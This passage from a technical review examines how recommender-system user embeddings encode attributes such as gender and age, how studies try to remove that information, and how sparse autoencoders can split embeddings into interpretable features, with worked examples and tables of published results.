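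Roy and colleagues also report that 74.5 percent of MovieLens users have ratings that fit the stereotype for their gender. But men are 71.7 percent of those users, so the figure would be 71.7 percent even if every user, male or female, had rated more films from the "male" genres. On Yahoo!Movie, their second dataset, the reported figure is 72.5 percent, and men are 71.1 percent of users.

### Attributes in the recommendations themselves

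Someone who glimpses a stranger's screen can see the recommendations but not the embeddings. In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) tested whether such recommendations reveal user attributes. They trained a factorisation machine, a relative of matrix factorisation that can take user attributes as extra inputs, both with and without those inputs. They then trained a logistic regression to predict each attribute from only the user's top 50 recommendations.

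Because the groups differ greatly in size, Slokom and colleagues measured success by the macro-averaged F1 score. For women, for example, precision is the share of users labelled "woman" who are women, and recall is the share of women whom the classifier labels "woman". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the macro average gives every group equal weight, so a classifier that ignores the smaller groups scores poorly. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), which infers people's attributes from the advertisements they saw, always guessing the most common employment status gave an accuracy of 56.7 percent but an F1 score of 24.1 percent.

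On MovieLens 1M, the classifier predicted gender with a score of 0.496 from the lists of the recommender that had no attributes as input. Always guessing the most common gender scored 0.419, and Slokom and colleagues conclude that the lists contain a weak but consistent signal. For gender, this baseline is too easy to beat. A classifier that predicted "man" at random 72 percent of the time would have an F1 of about 0.72 for men and 0.28 for women, for an average of 0.50. A score of 0.496 therefore doesn't establish that the lists carry a signal, though a better measure might find one.

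When the recommender also received each user's gender, the score rose slightly on MovieLens 1M, to 0.502, and from 0.486 to 0.535 on the smaller MovieLens 100K. The extra input improved the recommendations on MovieLens 100K but not on MovieLens 1M, where NDCG fell from 0.0743 to 0.0731 and the number of different films recommended fell from 1,988 to 1,703. Giving a recommender a user attribute can therefore make its output slightly more revealing without making it more accurate.

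*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports similar results from a larger test. Zhang and Liu used top-20 recommendation lists from LightGCN and varied what the person making the inference knew. On MovieLens 1M, a neural network that saw only which films were on a user's list predicted gender with at most 71.0 percent accuracy, just below the base rate. With the recommender's own film embeddings, the best result was 73.8 percent. Someone outside the company who also had many other users' viewing histories could train an imitation of the recommender and reach 76.4 percent, close to what Resheff and colleagues got from user embeddings.

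All of these results come from small public datasets. Published probes of the user embeddings inside large commercial recommenders are hard to find, so it is unclear how well the MovieLens figures apply to those systems. The closest in scale is Cold-Rec, another dataset in Zhang and Liu, which has about 240 million actions by 1.5 million users of Kandian, a service that recommends articles, videos and advertisements. Their best accuracy for gender on Cold-Rec was 67.6 percent, but they describe the mix of attributes only for MovieLens and Last.FM. Without the share of men among Kandian's users, it is impossible to tell how much better this is, if at all, than always guessing the more common gender. The result also concerns recommendation lists, and the company's own user embeddings may contain more information.

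### What the history already reveals

When a probe succeeds, it is tempting to say that the recommender has worked out the user's gender. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, shows why this goes too far. If a recommender with fixed weights computes a user's embedding from her history, then

information in the embedding about gender ≤ information in the history about gender

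This is because anyone who has the history and the recommender's weights can compute the embedding, and so can make every prediction that the embedding allows. The weights add information about how other people's choices go together, but they are the same for every user, so whatever distinguishes one user's embedding from another's must come from their histories. The inequality doesn't apply if the company also gives the recommender the user's age or location, since the embedding may then contain information that isn't in the history.

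A successful probe therefore shows that the embedding has kept some of the information in the user's history about the attribute, or made it easier to extract. The researcher's labels determine which side of the boundary is called "men"; training BPR doesn't require that distinction. With other labels, the same embeddings could equally be used to predict an attribute that nobody at the company has thought of.

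The inequality also helps to explain the strange result from adversarial training. Classifiers that see the full MovieLens ratings predict gender correctly about 80 percent of the time, yet a classifier reached 86 percent on the embeddings from the failed run. In adversarial training, each user's gender label affects the updates to her vector, so the vector no longer depends only on her history, and the labels probably leaked into the embeddings.

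Resheff and colleagues use the inequality to argue that leakage is unavoidable. They prove that the predictions must carry information about an attribute if the information each gives about a user's choices adds up to more than is needed to determine those choices. The embedding must then carry at least as much information about the attribute as the predictions do. They conclude that every meaningful recommender leaks every user characteristic, but the proof's condition is much stricter than being meaningful, so their experiment is much better evidence of leakage. Suppose it takes one bit of information to determine whether a user will like a film, and her age supplies 0.05 bits. The proof then covers only recommenders whose predictions supply more than 0.95 bits, which would make them almost perfect.

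The natural control, then, is to train a second probe on the raw history. Bhagat and colleagues make this comparison for their own classifier, which uses the film vectors from a matrix factorisation. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on how many men and women there are. The Politics-and-TV data has ratings of 50 television shows by 992 Americans, and Flixster is another film site. The last column compares how far the two methods' AUCs exceed 0.5.

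| Dataset and attribute | Logistic regression on all ratings | Classifier using factorisation | Share of the gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 0.865 | 0.827 | 90% |
| MovieLens, age | 0.906 | 0.825 | 80% |
| Politics-and-TV, gender | 0.756 | 0.683 | 71% |
| Politics-and-TV, party | 0.778 | 0.748 | 89% |
| Flixster, gender | 0.861 | 0.650 | 42% |

The raw ratings predict the attributes better than the factorisation in every case. Bhagat and colleagues let the factorisation learn separate rating tendencies for each group, so this isn't quite a probe of an ordinary recommender. But it shows that a score can be misleading without the control. An AUC of 0.748 for party looks worse than 0.825 for age, although the factorisation retains more of the ratings' information about party than about age.

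The order reverses when each user has given only a few ratings. In that setting, Bhagat and colleagues' system, which also chooses which films to ask users about, had an AUC 10 to 30 percent higher than logistic regression on MovieLens and Flixster. Part of this gain comes from better questions, since the rival classifiers had to use a cruder method of choosing them. The rest plausibly comes from the factorisation making the information in the ratings easier to use. A logistic regression on raw ratings has to learn a weight for each of some 3,000 films from labelled users alone, while the factorisation has already learned from everybody's ratings how ratings of different films are related. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which compares the best possible classifiers, because a classifier trained on a few hundred labels may be far from the best possible.

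Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of comparison into a general rule for probes. Each score needs a floor, which is how well some simple inputs predict the attribute, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. The useful number is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The last column of the table gives this number with guessing as the floor and the raw ratings as the ceiling. For film recommenders, a count of films by genre would be a stricter floor. A probe that only matched it would show that the embedding retains no more about gender than the genre counts do. Researchers can only estimate the ceiling, and Garg warns that too low an estimate makes the embedding look better than it is.

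Garg tested the method on a transformer trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, where the true ceiling is known. When the data became noisier, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share that the probe recovered hardly changed. The lower score was therefore not good evidence that the model's internal representation had become worse. Comparisons between recommenders can go wrong in the same way. In Roy and colleagues' tests, raw ratings predicted gender with an AUC of 0.86 on MovieLens and 0.81 on Yahoo!Movie, so embeddings that preserve taste equally well on both sites should still give a lower score on Yahoo!Movie. Garg also compared the results of four well-known probing studies of language models, including one on users' demographics, with what the text alone reveals. Some of the studies' claims held up, but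 the text itself largely accounted for others.

### Random labels and untrained models

A probe might also succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading information already in the embedding. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, addresses this problem for language models. Their control task gives every word a random label, so that "cat" might always belong to category 7. The same words recur in the test text, so a powerful probe can score well by memorising these meaningless labels. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. In their part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than multilayer networks of similar accuracy.

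Their control doesn't transfer directly to recommenders. The word "cat" appears in both the training and the test text, but each user should appear in only one of the two sets. If a researcher shuffles the gender labels, memorising them doesn't help with new users, so even a very powerful probe should do no better than the base rate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this pattern for a probe of sequence models. Over ten shuffles and three trained models, the average control accuracies on one task were between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.5, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect. Shuffling therefore reveals little about whether a probe is too powerful, but it is still worth doing because it catches mistakes, such as the same person appearing in both sets under two accounts.

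A closer equivalent would be to give each film a random label and each user the label of her highest-rated film. Fans of the same film would appear in both sets, so a powerful probe could learn the arbitrary grouping. The result would still be hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel and colleagues, argues that such a control is a poor stand-in for a natural task because the best model for it only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when random weights replace the language model's trained ones. The control score therefore depends on the embedding as well as the probe, and subtracting it may penalise an embedding for keeping its inputs easy to tell apart.

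An untrained recommender with random weights is a useful control. The researcher builds the model, skips the training and runs the same probe on it. This control is trivial for matrix factorisation, because an untrained user vector is just random numbers unrelated to the user's choices. But LightGCN's message passing adds up the vectors of the films a user has seen. Even if those vectors are random, two people who watched the same films get similar sums, so the total keeps a rough record of their histories. SASRec also computes its embeddings from the history, so an untrained version would probably reveal something about gender as well. Only the difference between the probe's results on the trained and untrained versions can be attributed to training.

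### What the labels record

Every figure for MovieLens depends on members' unverified self-reports, which allow only two values for gender. If 5 percent of members ticked the wrong box at random, a probe that always identified the true gender would score only 95 percent. A probe trained on two labels also has to assign one of them to everyone, including people who would have chosen neither. Roy and colleagues treat gender as binary in both of their datasets, and Zhang and Liu exclude Last.FM users who left the gender field blank.

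Age labels depend on how researchers divide the age range. Resheff and colleagues use seven groups, while Bhagat and colleagues use two, 18 to 35 and 36 to 65. The second task is easier, but it groups a 35-year-old viewer with 18-year-olds rather than 36-year-olds.

The people who withhold an attribute may also differ from those who disclose it. Bhagat and colleagues describe an attack on privacy-conscious users who withhold their gender, but they tested it only on users who had disclosed theirs, because they needed the true answers to check its accuracy. If people with unusual tastes for their gender are more reluctant to state it, a probe will be less accurate on users who withhold their gender than published results suggest.

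## Removing an attribute to see whether it was used

A successful probe shows that user embeddings encode an attribute such as gender, but not that the recommender uses it. One test is to erase gender from the embeddings and compare the recommendations before and after. If the erasure is complete and the recommendations stay the same, the recommender did not need gender to produce them.

This inference can fail in several ways. If some information about gender remains, the recommender may still rely on it, so unchanged recommendations are weak evidence that it ignored gender. Recommendations can also change for reasons other than the recommender's use of gender. If men in a log watch more war films than women, making their embeddings look alike also removes some information about who likes war films, and that loss alone could make the recommendations worse. Finally, some methods retrain the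 recommender with the erasure built in, which produces a different model. If the new model ranks films as well as the original, gender wasn't needed, but the original may still have used it.

Most of the methods come from privacy research, where the aim is to stop outsiders from inferring users' attributes. The experiments therefore measure what an attacker can recover much more carefully than they measure what the recommender used.

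### Projecting out a direction

The gender probe in the earlier example had weights w = (1.5, −0.5), and its prediction for a user depends only on the dot product w·p. Subtracting the part of the embedding that lies along w makes the probe useless:

p′ = p − (w·p / w·w) w

For Gus, at (1.0, −1.2), w·p is 2.1 and w·w is 2.5. The formula subtracts 0.84 times w, or (1.26, −0.42), which moves him to (−0.26, −0.78). It moves every user onto the line through the origin perpendicular to w, where the probe gives everyone a 0.55 probability of being a man. Gus's scores change as follows.

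| Film | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| *Dumb and Dumber* | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| *Braveheart* | 0.04 | −0.88 |
| *The Color Purple* | −1.86 | −0.39 |

After the projection, *The Color Purple* overtakes *Braveheart* in his ranking, so the direction affects the ranking. But a woman with the same embedding would see the same change, because the direction includes a taste for films geared toward men, and the projection removes that taste from the embedding of every user who has it.

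A new probe may still be able to predict gender from what is left. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) therefore trains another linear probe, projects out its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats the base rate. Each round removes a dimension, along with any information about tastes that lies along it. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) takes only one step. If men and women have the same average embedding, a logistic regression can do no better than give everyone the same probability. LEACE makes the averages equal while minimizing the average squared distance the embeddings move.

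A nonlinear classifier can still predict gender when the averages for men and women are equal. Suppose that on the one remaining coordinate half the men are at −2 and half at 2, while half the women are at −1 and half at 1. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight. A small neural network can still identify everyone's gender from their distance from zero.

### Training against an adversary

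*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) applies to Mult-VAE the approach that Resheff and colleagues had tried on matrix factorisation. Its model, Adv-MultVAE, has an extra network, the adversary, that learns to predict gender from the user embedding. As before, the recommender minimises L_rec − λ L_adv, its usual error minus λ times the adversary's error. A gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the adversary lets both train in a single pass. The layer passes the embedding on unchanged but multiplies the gradient that comes back by −λ, so if raising a coordinate of the embedding would reduce the adversary's error, the reversed gradient lowers it.

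Ganhör and colleagues tested the model on MovieLens 1M and on a set of 19,972 Last.FM listeners, with users whose histories were left out of the recommender's training data. They then froze the model and trained a new gender classifier, the attacker, on its embeddings.

| Data | Model | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Mult-VAE, best epoch | 70.7% | 0.621 |
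| MovieLens 1M | Mult-VAE, last epoch | 69.3% | 0.591 |
| MovieLens 1M | Adv-MultVAE | 57.2% | 0.593 |
| Last.FM | Mult-VAE, best epoch | 71.7% | 0.211 |
| Last.FM | Mult-VAE, last epoch | 71.7% | 0.206 |
| Last.FM | Adv-MultVAE | 60.9% | 0.206 |

Overfitting probably explains the entire 4.5 percent drop in NDCG on MovieLens, from 0.621 to 0.593, when gender is removed. Ganhör and colleagues chose the ordinary model from the training round, or epoch, with the best NDCG on validation data. They chose the adversarial model from the epoch where the adversary did worst, usually near the end, when both models were overfitting. An ordinary Mult-VAE from the last epoch ranks films no better than the adversarial one.

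This suggests that the recommender doesn't need gender information, but the attacker still predicted gender better than chance on both datasets. New attackers also did consistently better than the adversary used in training, so an adversary's falling to chance is weak evidence that the information is gone.

Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, added a second adversary to remove gender and age together, and also removed each attribute alone. On MovieLens 1M, removing only age reduced NDCG@10 from 0.627 to 0.625 and barely lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy on gender, from 69.8 to 69.3 percent. Removing only gender hardly changed the attacker's error on age. With both adversaries at the setting that hid gender best, balanced accuracy on gender was 57.1 percent, compared with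 59.1 percent with the gender adversary alone. The standard deviation across test groups was more than five points, so this difference means little.

### Making groups indistinguishable

In adversarial training, the recommender learns to defeat one particular classifier. If the embeddings of men and women had the same distribution, no classifier, linear or not, could separate them. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to achieve this by moving each group's embeddings towards a shared target distribution during training. They measure the remaining gap with the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible average squared distance that points must move to turn one cloud of points into another.

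Suppose each person is represented by one coordinate, with two men at 1 and 3 and two women at 0 and 2. The plan that matches the women to the men with the least movement shifts each woman up by 1, so the average distance moved is 1. If both groups instead move to a target halfway between them, with points at 0.5 and 2.5, everyone moves by only 0.5. The groups then coincide, but two people of the same gender are still 2 apart, so differences in taste within each group remain.

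RAID puts the target closer to the larger group, so that fewer users have to move far. It also rewards a spread-out target, because a target squeezed into one spot would hide gender by making all users alike. The recommender first trains normally, and then minimises

L_rec + η × (sum of the groups' squared distances to the target)

where η sets the weight of the defence.

Feng and colleagues used four datasets: MovieLens 1M, two Last.FM collections (LFM-2B and Last.fm-360K), and KuaiSAR, a log with anonymised user attributes from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. They tested LightGCN and two neural variants of matrix factorisation, deep matrix factorisation (DMF) and neural collaborative filtering (NCF). Their main attacker was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on 80 percent of users and tested on the rest. The table gives the results for gender.

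| Data | Recommender | Attacker before | Attacker after | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | DMF | 74.9% | 50.0% | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| MovieLens 1M | NCF | 74.9% | 50.0% | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| MovieLens 1M | LightGCN | 70.2% | 50.0% | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| LFM-2B | DMF | 68.0% | 50.0% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| LFM-2B | NCF | 67.8% | 50.0% | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| LFM-2B | LightGCN | 61.6% | 50.0% | 0.018 | 0.016 |
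| Last.fm-360K | DMF | 71.2% | 48.6% | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Last.fm-360K | NCF | 71.6% | 50.0% | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| Last.fm-360K | LightGCN | 73.1% | 64.4% | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The NDCG values are far below those of Ganhör and colleagues, mainly because only one item per user is hidden here, rather than a fifth of the user's history. Across all datasets and attributes, RAID reduced NDCG by an average of 6.0 percent, and adversarial training reduced it by 14.8 percent.

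The clearest evidence that a recommender can work without gender information comes from DMF on Last.fm-360K, where the attacker could no longer predict gender better than chance and NDCG did not change. LightGCN also kept its NDCG on this dataset, but the attacker could still predict gender fairly well, so the result is much weaker evidence. On MovieLens, NDCG fell by 11 to 13 percent in all three models.

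That loss may include damage from the removal procedure itself, so it doesn't measure how much gender was worth to the recommender. Feng and colleagues also removed age from the LFM-2B embeddings, although their attacker could hardly predict age even before removal. With three age groups, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 33.3 percent, and the attacker reached 33.6 percent on the original LightGCN embeddings. Removing age still lowered NDCG@10 from 0.018 to 0.015. Unless the attacker missed age information in the embeddings, the procedure itself caused most of that drop.

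Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, change only the user embeddings, after training has ended. This suits a test of use better, because the item vectors and the rest of the model stay as they were. LEGO trains a network q to predict the attribute from the embedding, and uses it to estimate how much information about the attribute the embedding holds:

average log q(user's own attribute) − average log q(attribute of a random user)

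With equal numbers of men and women, a network that always assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 produces an estimate of −0.22 + 0.92, or about 0.69. If it assigns 0.5 for everyone, the estimate is zero. LEGO shifts the embeddings to reduce the estimate, while limiting how far they move from their original positions. To remove several attributes, it makes a separate version of the embeddings for each one and takes a weighted average, with weights chosen to leave the least information about all the attributes.

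Yu and colleagues tested LEGO on MovieLens 100K, MovieLens 1M and KuaiSAR, using the same kind of attacker as Feng and colleagues. The table shows the results for MovieLens 1M. The attack score for three attributes is the average of the scores for gender, age (three groups) and occupation (21 categories). Random guessing would average 29.4 percent.

| Recommender | Removed | Attacker before | Attacker after | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after |
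|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Gender | 76.1% | 47.5% | 0.0410 | 0.0397 |
| LightGCN | Gender | 71.3% | 51.2% | 0.0460 | 0.0450 |
| Mult-VAE | Gender | 72.1% | 53.2% | 0.0440 | 0.0440 |
| NCF | All three | 51.3% | 41.6% | 0.0410 | 0.0400 |
| LightGCN | All three | 48.3% | 39.0% | 0.0460 | 0.0450 |
| Mult-VAE | All three | 49.4% | 39.6% | 0.0440 | 0.0440 |

Removing gender alone nearly eliminates it and lowers NDCG by at most about 3 percent. Removing all three attributes also lowers NDCG only slightly, but the attacker still scores about ten points above guessing. The averages over all of LEGO's tests don't show this difference between removing one attribute and removing several.

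In one experiment, Yu and colleagues measured how much removing one attribute also removes information about another. On LightGCN, the attacker predicted occupation with a balanced accuracy of 11.4 percent, against 4.8 percent for guessing. After they removed only gender, this fell to 9.4 percent, so the attacker also lost about a third of its advantage on occupation. If the recommendations had changed, it would have been impossible to tell whether gender or occupation was responsible. Removing only occupation barely affected the attacker's accuracy on gender, which fell from 71.3 to 70.7 percent.

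### When the data stay on the user's phone

In a federated recommender, each user's history and embedding stay on her own device, which sends only updates to the shared parts of the model. RAID's approach can't work here because no device has other people's embeddings to compare. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains an adversary across the devices. Each device reverses the gradient only when the adversary has guessed its user's attribute correctly, since a wrong guess gives little guidance about what to remove.

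The adversary's own gradients can reveal a user's gender. In its last layer, the gradient for each answer is proportional to the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the user's gender and 0 for the other. If the adversary gives a woman a 0.6 probability of being a woman, these differences are −0.4 for "woman" and 0.4 for "man". Anyone who receives the update can read her gender from the signs. With an ordinary adversary, an attack on the gradients recovered gender with up to 90 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues added random noise to the adversary's internal values, which reduced the attack's accuracy to 58 percent on the model where it had worked best.

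They tested three federated recommenders on MovieLens 100K, MovieLens 1M and Last.FM. On MovieLens 1M, the attacker's balanced accuracy in predicting gender fell from 70.3 to 51.4 percent with a federated NCF, and NDCG@10 fell from 0.390 to 0.352. With a federated Mult-VAE, NDCG@10 fell less, from 0.417 to 0.399, but the attacker still reached 55.4 percent. With FedRAP, a model that gives each user their own corrections to the shared item vectors, NDCG@10 rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.244, but the attacker's accuracy fell only from 70.9 to 62.8 percent.

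Li and colleagues trained the attacker on 20 percent of users, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass. When Feng and colleagues varied this share on unprotected embeddings, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender rose from 70.9 percent with 20 percent of users to 75.7 percent with 80 percent.

### Stronger attackers and recommendation lists

Feng and colleagues also attacked RAID's MovieLens embeddings with decision trees, support vector machines, nearest neighbours, boosted ensembles and networks of up to four layers. Balanced accuracy for gender ranged from 41.0 percent for the support vector machine to 53.5 percent for XGBoost. These results are much better evidence of removal than the failure of a single network. Yu and colleagues report only the one-hidden-layer attacker, so their scores are weaker evidence about whether a different classifier could recover the attributes.

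The 41.0 percent is odd, since a classifier with nothing to learn from should score about 50. This probably happens because RAID balances men and women over all users. If the men in the attacker's training set lean slightly one way, the men in the test set have to lean the other way, and the classifier is wrong more often than right. An attacker who realised this could reverse every answer and reach 59 percent. When Feng and colleagues varied how often RAID recalculates its target, the attacker scored 58 to 60 percent on LightGCN with MovieLens 1M, which conflicts with the 50 percent in their main results.

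Adversarial training did much worse against other attackers. It raised the balanced accuracy of a nearest-neighbour attacker on age from 50.9 to 69.4 percent. On Last.fm-360K with NCF, even the standard attacker's score for gender rose from 71.6 to 98.2 percent. As in the failed run of Resheff and colleagues, the training probably encoded the labels in the embeddings instead of removing them.

All of these methods use attribute labels to hide the attribute. Feng and colleagues first drop users without a recorded attribute, and LEGO directly adjusts the embeddings of users whose attributes it has. These two sets of results therefore don't show that a company could protect people who never stated their gender. Adv-MultVAE's test is more relevant to those people because it applies the trained encoder to new users without using their labels. That may be why the attacker's success falls less in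 that test than in the others.

The attacks in these studies mainly target user embeddings rather than recommendation lists. If a list depended only on a perfectly cleaned embedding and fixed item vectors, it couldn't reveal gender either, by the data processing inequality. But recommenders usually leave out items the user already has, so a list missing the most popular war films may suggest that the user has seen them, even if the embedding contains no trace of gender. Ganhör and colleagues describe an earlier model by Beigi and colleagues whose adversary uses the recommendations instead of the embeddings. Repeating Zhang and Liu's attack on LightGCN's lists after applying RAID or LEGO could show whether removing gender from the embeddings also removes it from the lists.

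### What ranking quality can show about use

The attacker's score is what matters for privacy, but finding out whether the recommender used an attribute requires looking at its recommendations, which these studies summarise with average ranking scores. How far those scores fall depends heavily on the removal method. On LightGCN with MovieLens 1M, LEGO reduced the attacker's score on gender to 51.2 percent and lowered NDCG by 2 percent. Yu and colleagues also tested D2DFR, an older method that aligns the groups' distributions after training. It reduced the attacker's score to 49.0 percent but lowered NDCG by 35 percent. The recommender and the attribute were the same, so most of the larger loss must come from damage beyond the removal of gender. On NCF, D2DFR even raised NDCG slightly.

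A small loss of accuracy is therefore more informative than a large one. If one method removes nearly all the gender information and lowers the ranking score by 2 percent, that information accounts for little more than 2 percent of the score, even if other methods lower it further. For film and music recommenders, the evidence suggests that gender information in the embedding contributes little to average accuracy.

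That still doesn't show that the recommender doesn't use gender. NDCG depends only on where the hidden items rank, so a recommender could replace nine of a user's ten films and keep its score if the hidden film stayed in place. The recommender might have used gender to choose among films that were equally good guesses.

An average can also hide losses for one group. Suppose men are 72 percent of users, as in MovieLens 1M, and both groups start with an NDCG of 0.050. If the men's score rises to 0.052 and the women's falls to 0.045, the average is still 0.050, even though the women's score has dropped by 10 percent.

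A more direct test would keep the item vectors fixed, as LEGO does, and count how many items change in each user's top ten, separately for men and women. It would also need a control for damage done by the procedure, such as removing random labels assigned to users in the same proportions. If removing gender changed the lists no more than removing random labels did, there would be little reason to think the recommender had used gender.

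## Splitting user embeddings into sparse features

Probing and removal both start with an attribute that the researcher has chosen and can label, so they can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks each embedding into a few parts without using labels, and the researcher then tries to name the parts. The method became popular in research on language models, and it is based on a hypothesis about how neural networks represent many concepts with few numbers.

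### More concepts than coordinates

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every concept has its own direction. An embedding is then the sum of the directions of all the concepts that apply, each multiplied by how strongly that concept applies. An embedding with 64 coordinates has room for only 64 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A network can therefore store more concepts than the embedding has coordinates if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

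Elhage and colleagues showed this with small networks that compress five made-up concepts into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

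In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, the dot products are 1 with its own direction, 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The network can remove these errors by setting every value below, say, 0.4 to zero. But if two concepts that aren't neighbours are both present at strength 1, the dot products are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent concept between them. The network then detects the wrong concept, so overlap works only if such combinations are rare.

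Customers' interests plausibly meet this condition, since most people don't have a newborn, keep a dog or brew their own beer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model, notes that directions can stay at right angles as long as the network represents no more concepts than it has coordinates. If it represents more, the directions have to overlap.

It is less clear whether recommenders do this. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their networks also rely on a nonlinear step to filter out the errors that overlap causes. Matrix factorisation and LightGCN have no such step when they score an item, so any overlap between concepts affects the dot product directly.

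### One user, two readings

Suppose a shop's recommender stores "dog owner" along (1, 0) and "new parent" along (0.6, 0.8). A user who is 0.7 dog owner and 0.3 new parent has the embedding

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24)

The dot products of this embedding with the two directions are 0.88 and 0.72, and the 0.72 greatly overstates how much of a new parent she is. To recover 0.7 and 0.3, a researcher has to know both directions and correct for their overlap.

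A researcher who sees only (0.88, 0.24) could just as well write it as 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1), and call the user a dog owner with a slight interest in gardening. Both readings use two features. The strengths add up to 1.12 in this reading and 1.00 in the other, but the smaller total isn't good evidence that the other reading is right. A single feature in the exact direction of this user's embedding would reconstruct it with a strength of only 0.91, and that feature might describe nobody else.

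Choosing between the readings requires looking at the other users' embeddings. The table shows how many features each pair of directions needs to reconstruct the embeddings of 100 hypothetical users.

| Users | Number | With (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | With (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog owners only | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| New parents only | 45 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.10 | 1.55 |

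The reading with new parents needs fewer features because 45 users lie exactly along (0.6, 0.8). If those users were at (0, 1) instead, the gardening reading would be better, because the new-parent reading could rebuild them only with a strength of −0.75 for "dog owner", and sparse autoencoders don't normally allow negative strengths.

Correlations among users can also make the features misleading. If every new parent in the log owned a dog, and the two traits always appeared in the same proportion, the autoencoder could reconstruct both with one combined feature instead of two. Training would then not push it to separate the two concepts, however distinct they are to people.

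### Encoder, decoder and penalty

A sparse autoencoder searches for a set of directions that can rebuild all users' embeddings with few features each. It has an encoder, which turns an embedding x into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximate embedding x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version as

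z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_pre and b_enc are learned constants. The squared term in the loss measures the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight.

In the example with dogs and babies, the encoder could use the weights (1, −0.75) for "dog owner" and (0, 1.25) for "new parent", with the constants at zero. For the user at (0.88, 0.24), these give 0.88 − 0.18 = 0.70 for "dog owner" and 1.25 × 0.24 = 0.30 for "new parent", and the decoder rebuilds her embedding exactly. When there are more features than coordinates, no fixed set of weights can recover the right values for every combination of features, so the encoder relies on setting small values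 to zero.

The directions also need a fixed length. Otherwise training could double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction.

The L1 penalty makes all strengths too small. If a feature's true strength is 0.7 and nothing else is active, the autoencoder minimises (0.7 − z)² + λz, where z is the estimated strength. The best value is z = 0.7 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.6. At the same λ, the penalty reduces the estimate to zero for any feature with a true strength below 0.1.

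Gao and colleagues recommend an alternative, the Top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

This needs no penalty, so it doesn't shrink the strengths of the active features, and it lets the researcher set their number directly. In their tests on language models, it also rebuilt the vectors more accurately for a given number of active features. A drawback for recommenders is that someone with one interest gets as many active features as someone with twenty. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026), a paper on steering recommenders, distinguishes the same two approaches.

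Top-k training often leaves many features dead, meaning that they are never active. A feature outside the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so training gives it no signal about how to improve, and it may stay outside for good. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features died. They reduced this to 7 percent in their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features, by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by adding an auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss takes the error e = x − x̂ that the active features leave behind, and trains the most promising dead features to rebuild it:

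auxiliary loss = ‖e − ê‖²

where ê is the dead features' reconstruction of e. This doesn't always work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on artificial data, reports that the number of dead features still rises when few may be active at once, although many of them do occasionally fire.

### Naming a thousand features

Wang and colleagues adapted the Top-k autoencoder to recommenders under the name RecSAE. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they applied it to LightGCN, SASRec, matrix factorisation trained with BPR, and TiMiRec, a sequential recommender that models several interests per user. The datasets were Amazon groceries, MovieLens 1M, Last.FM and Yelp business reviews. All the recommenders had embeddings of 64 coordinates, which RecSAE expanded to 1,024 features, with 8 active for each user.

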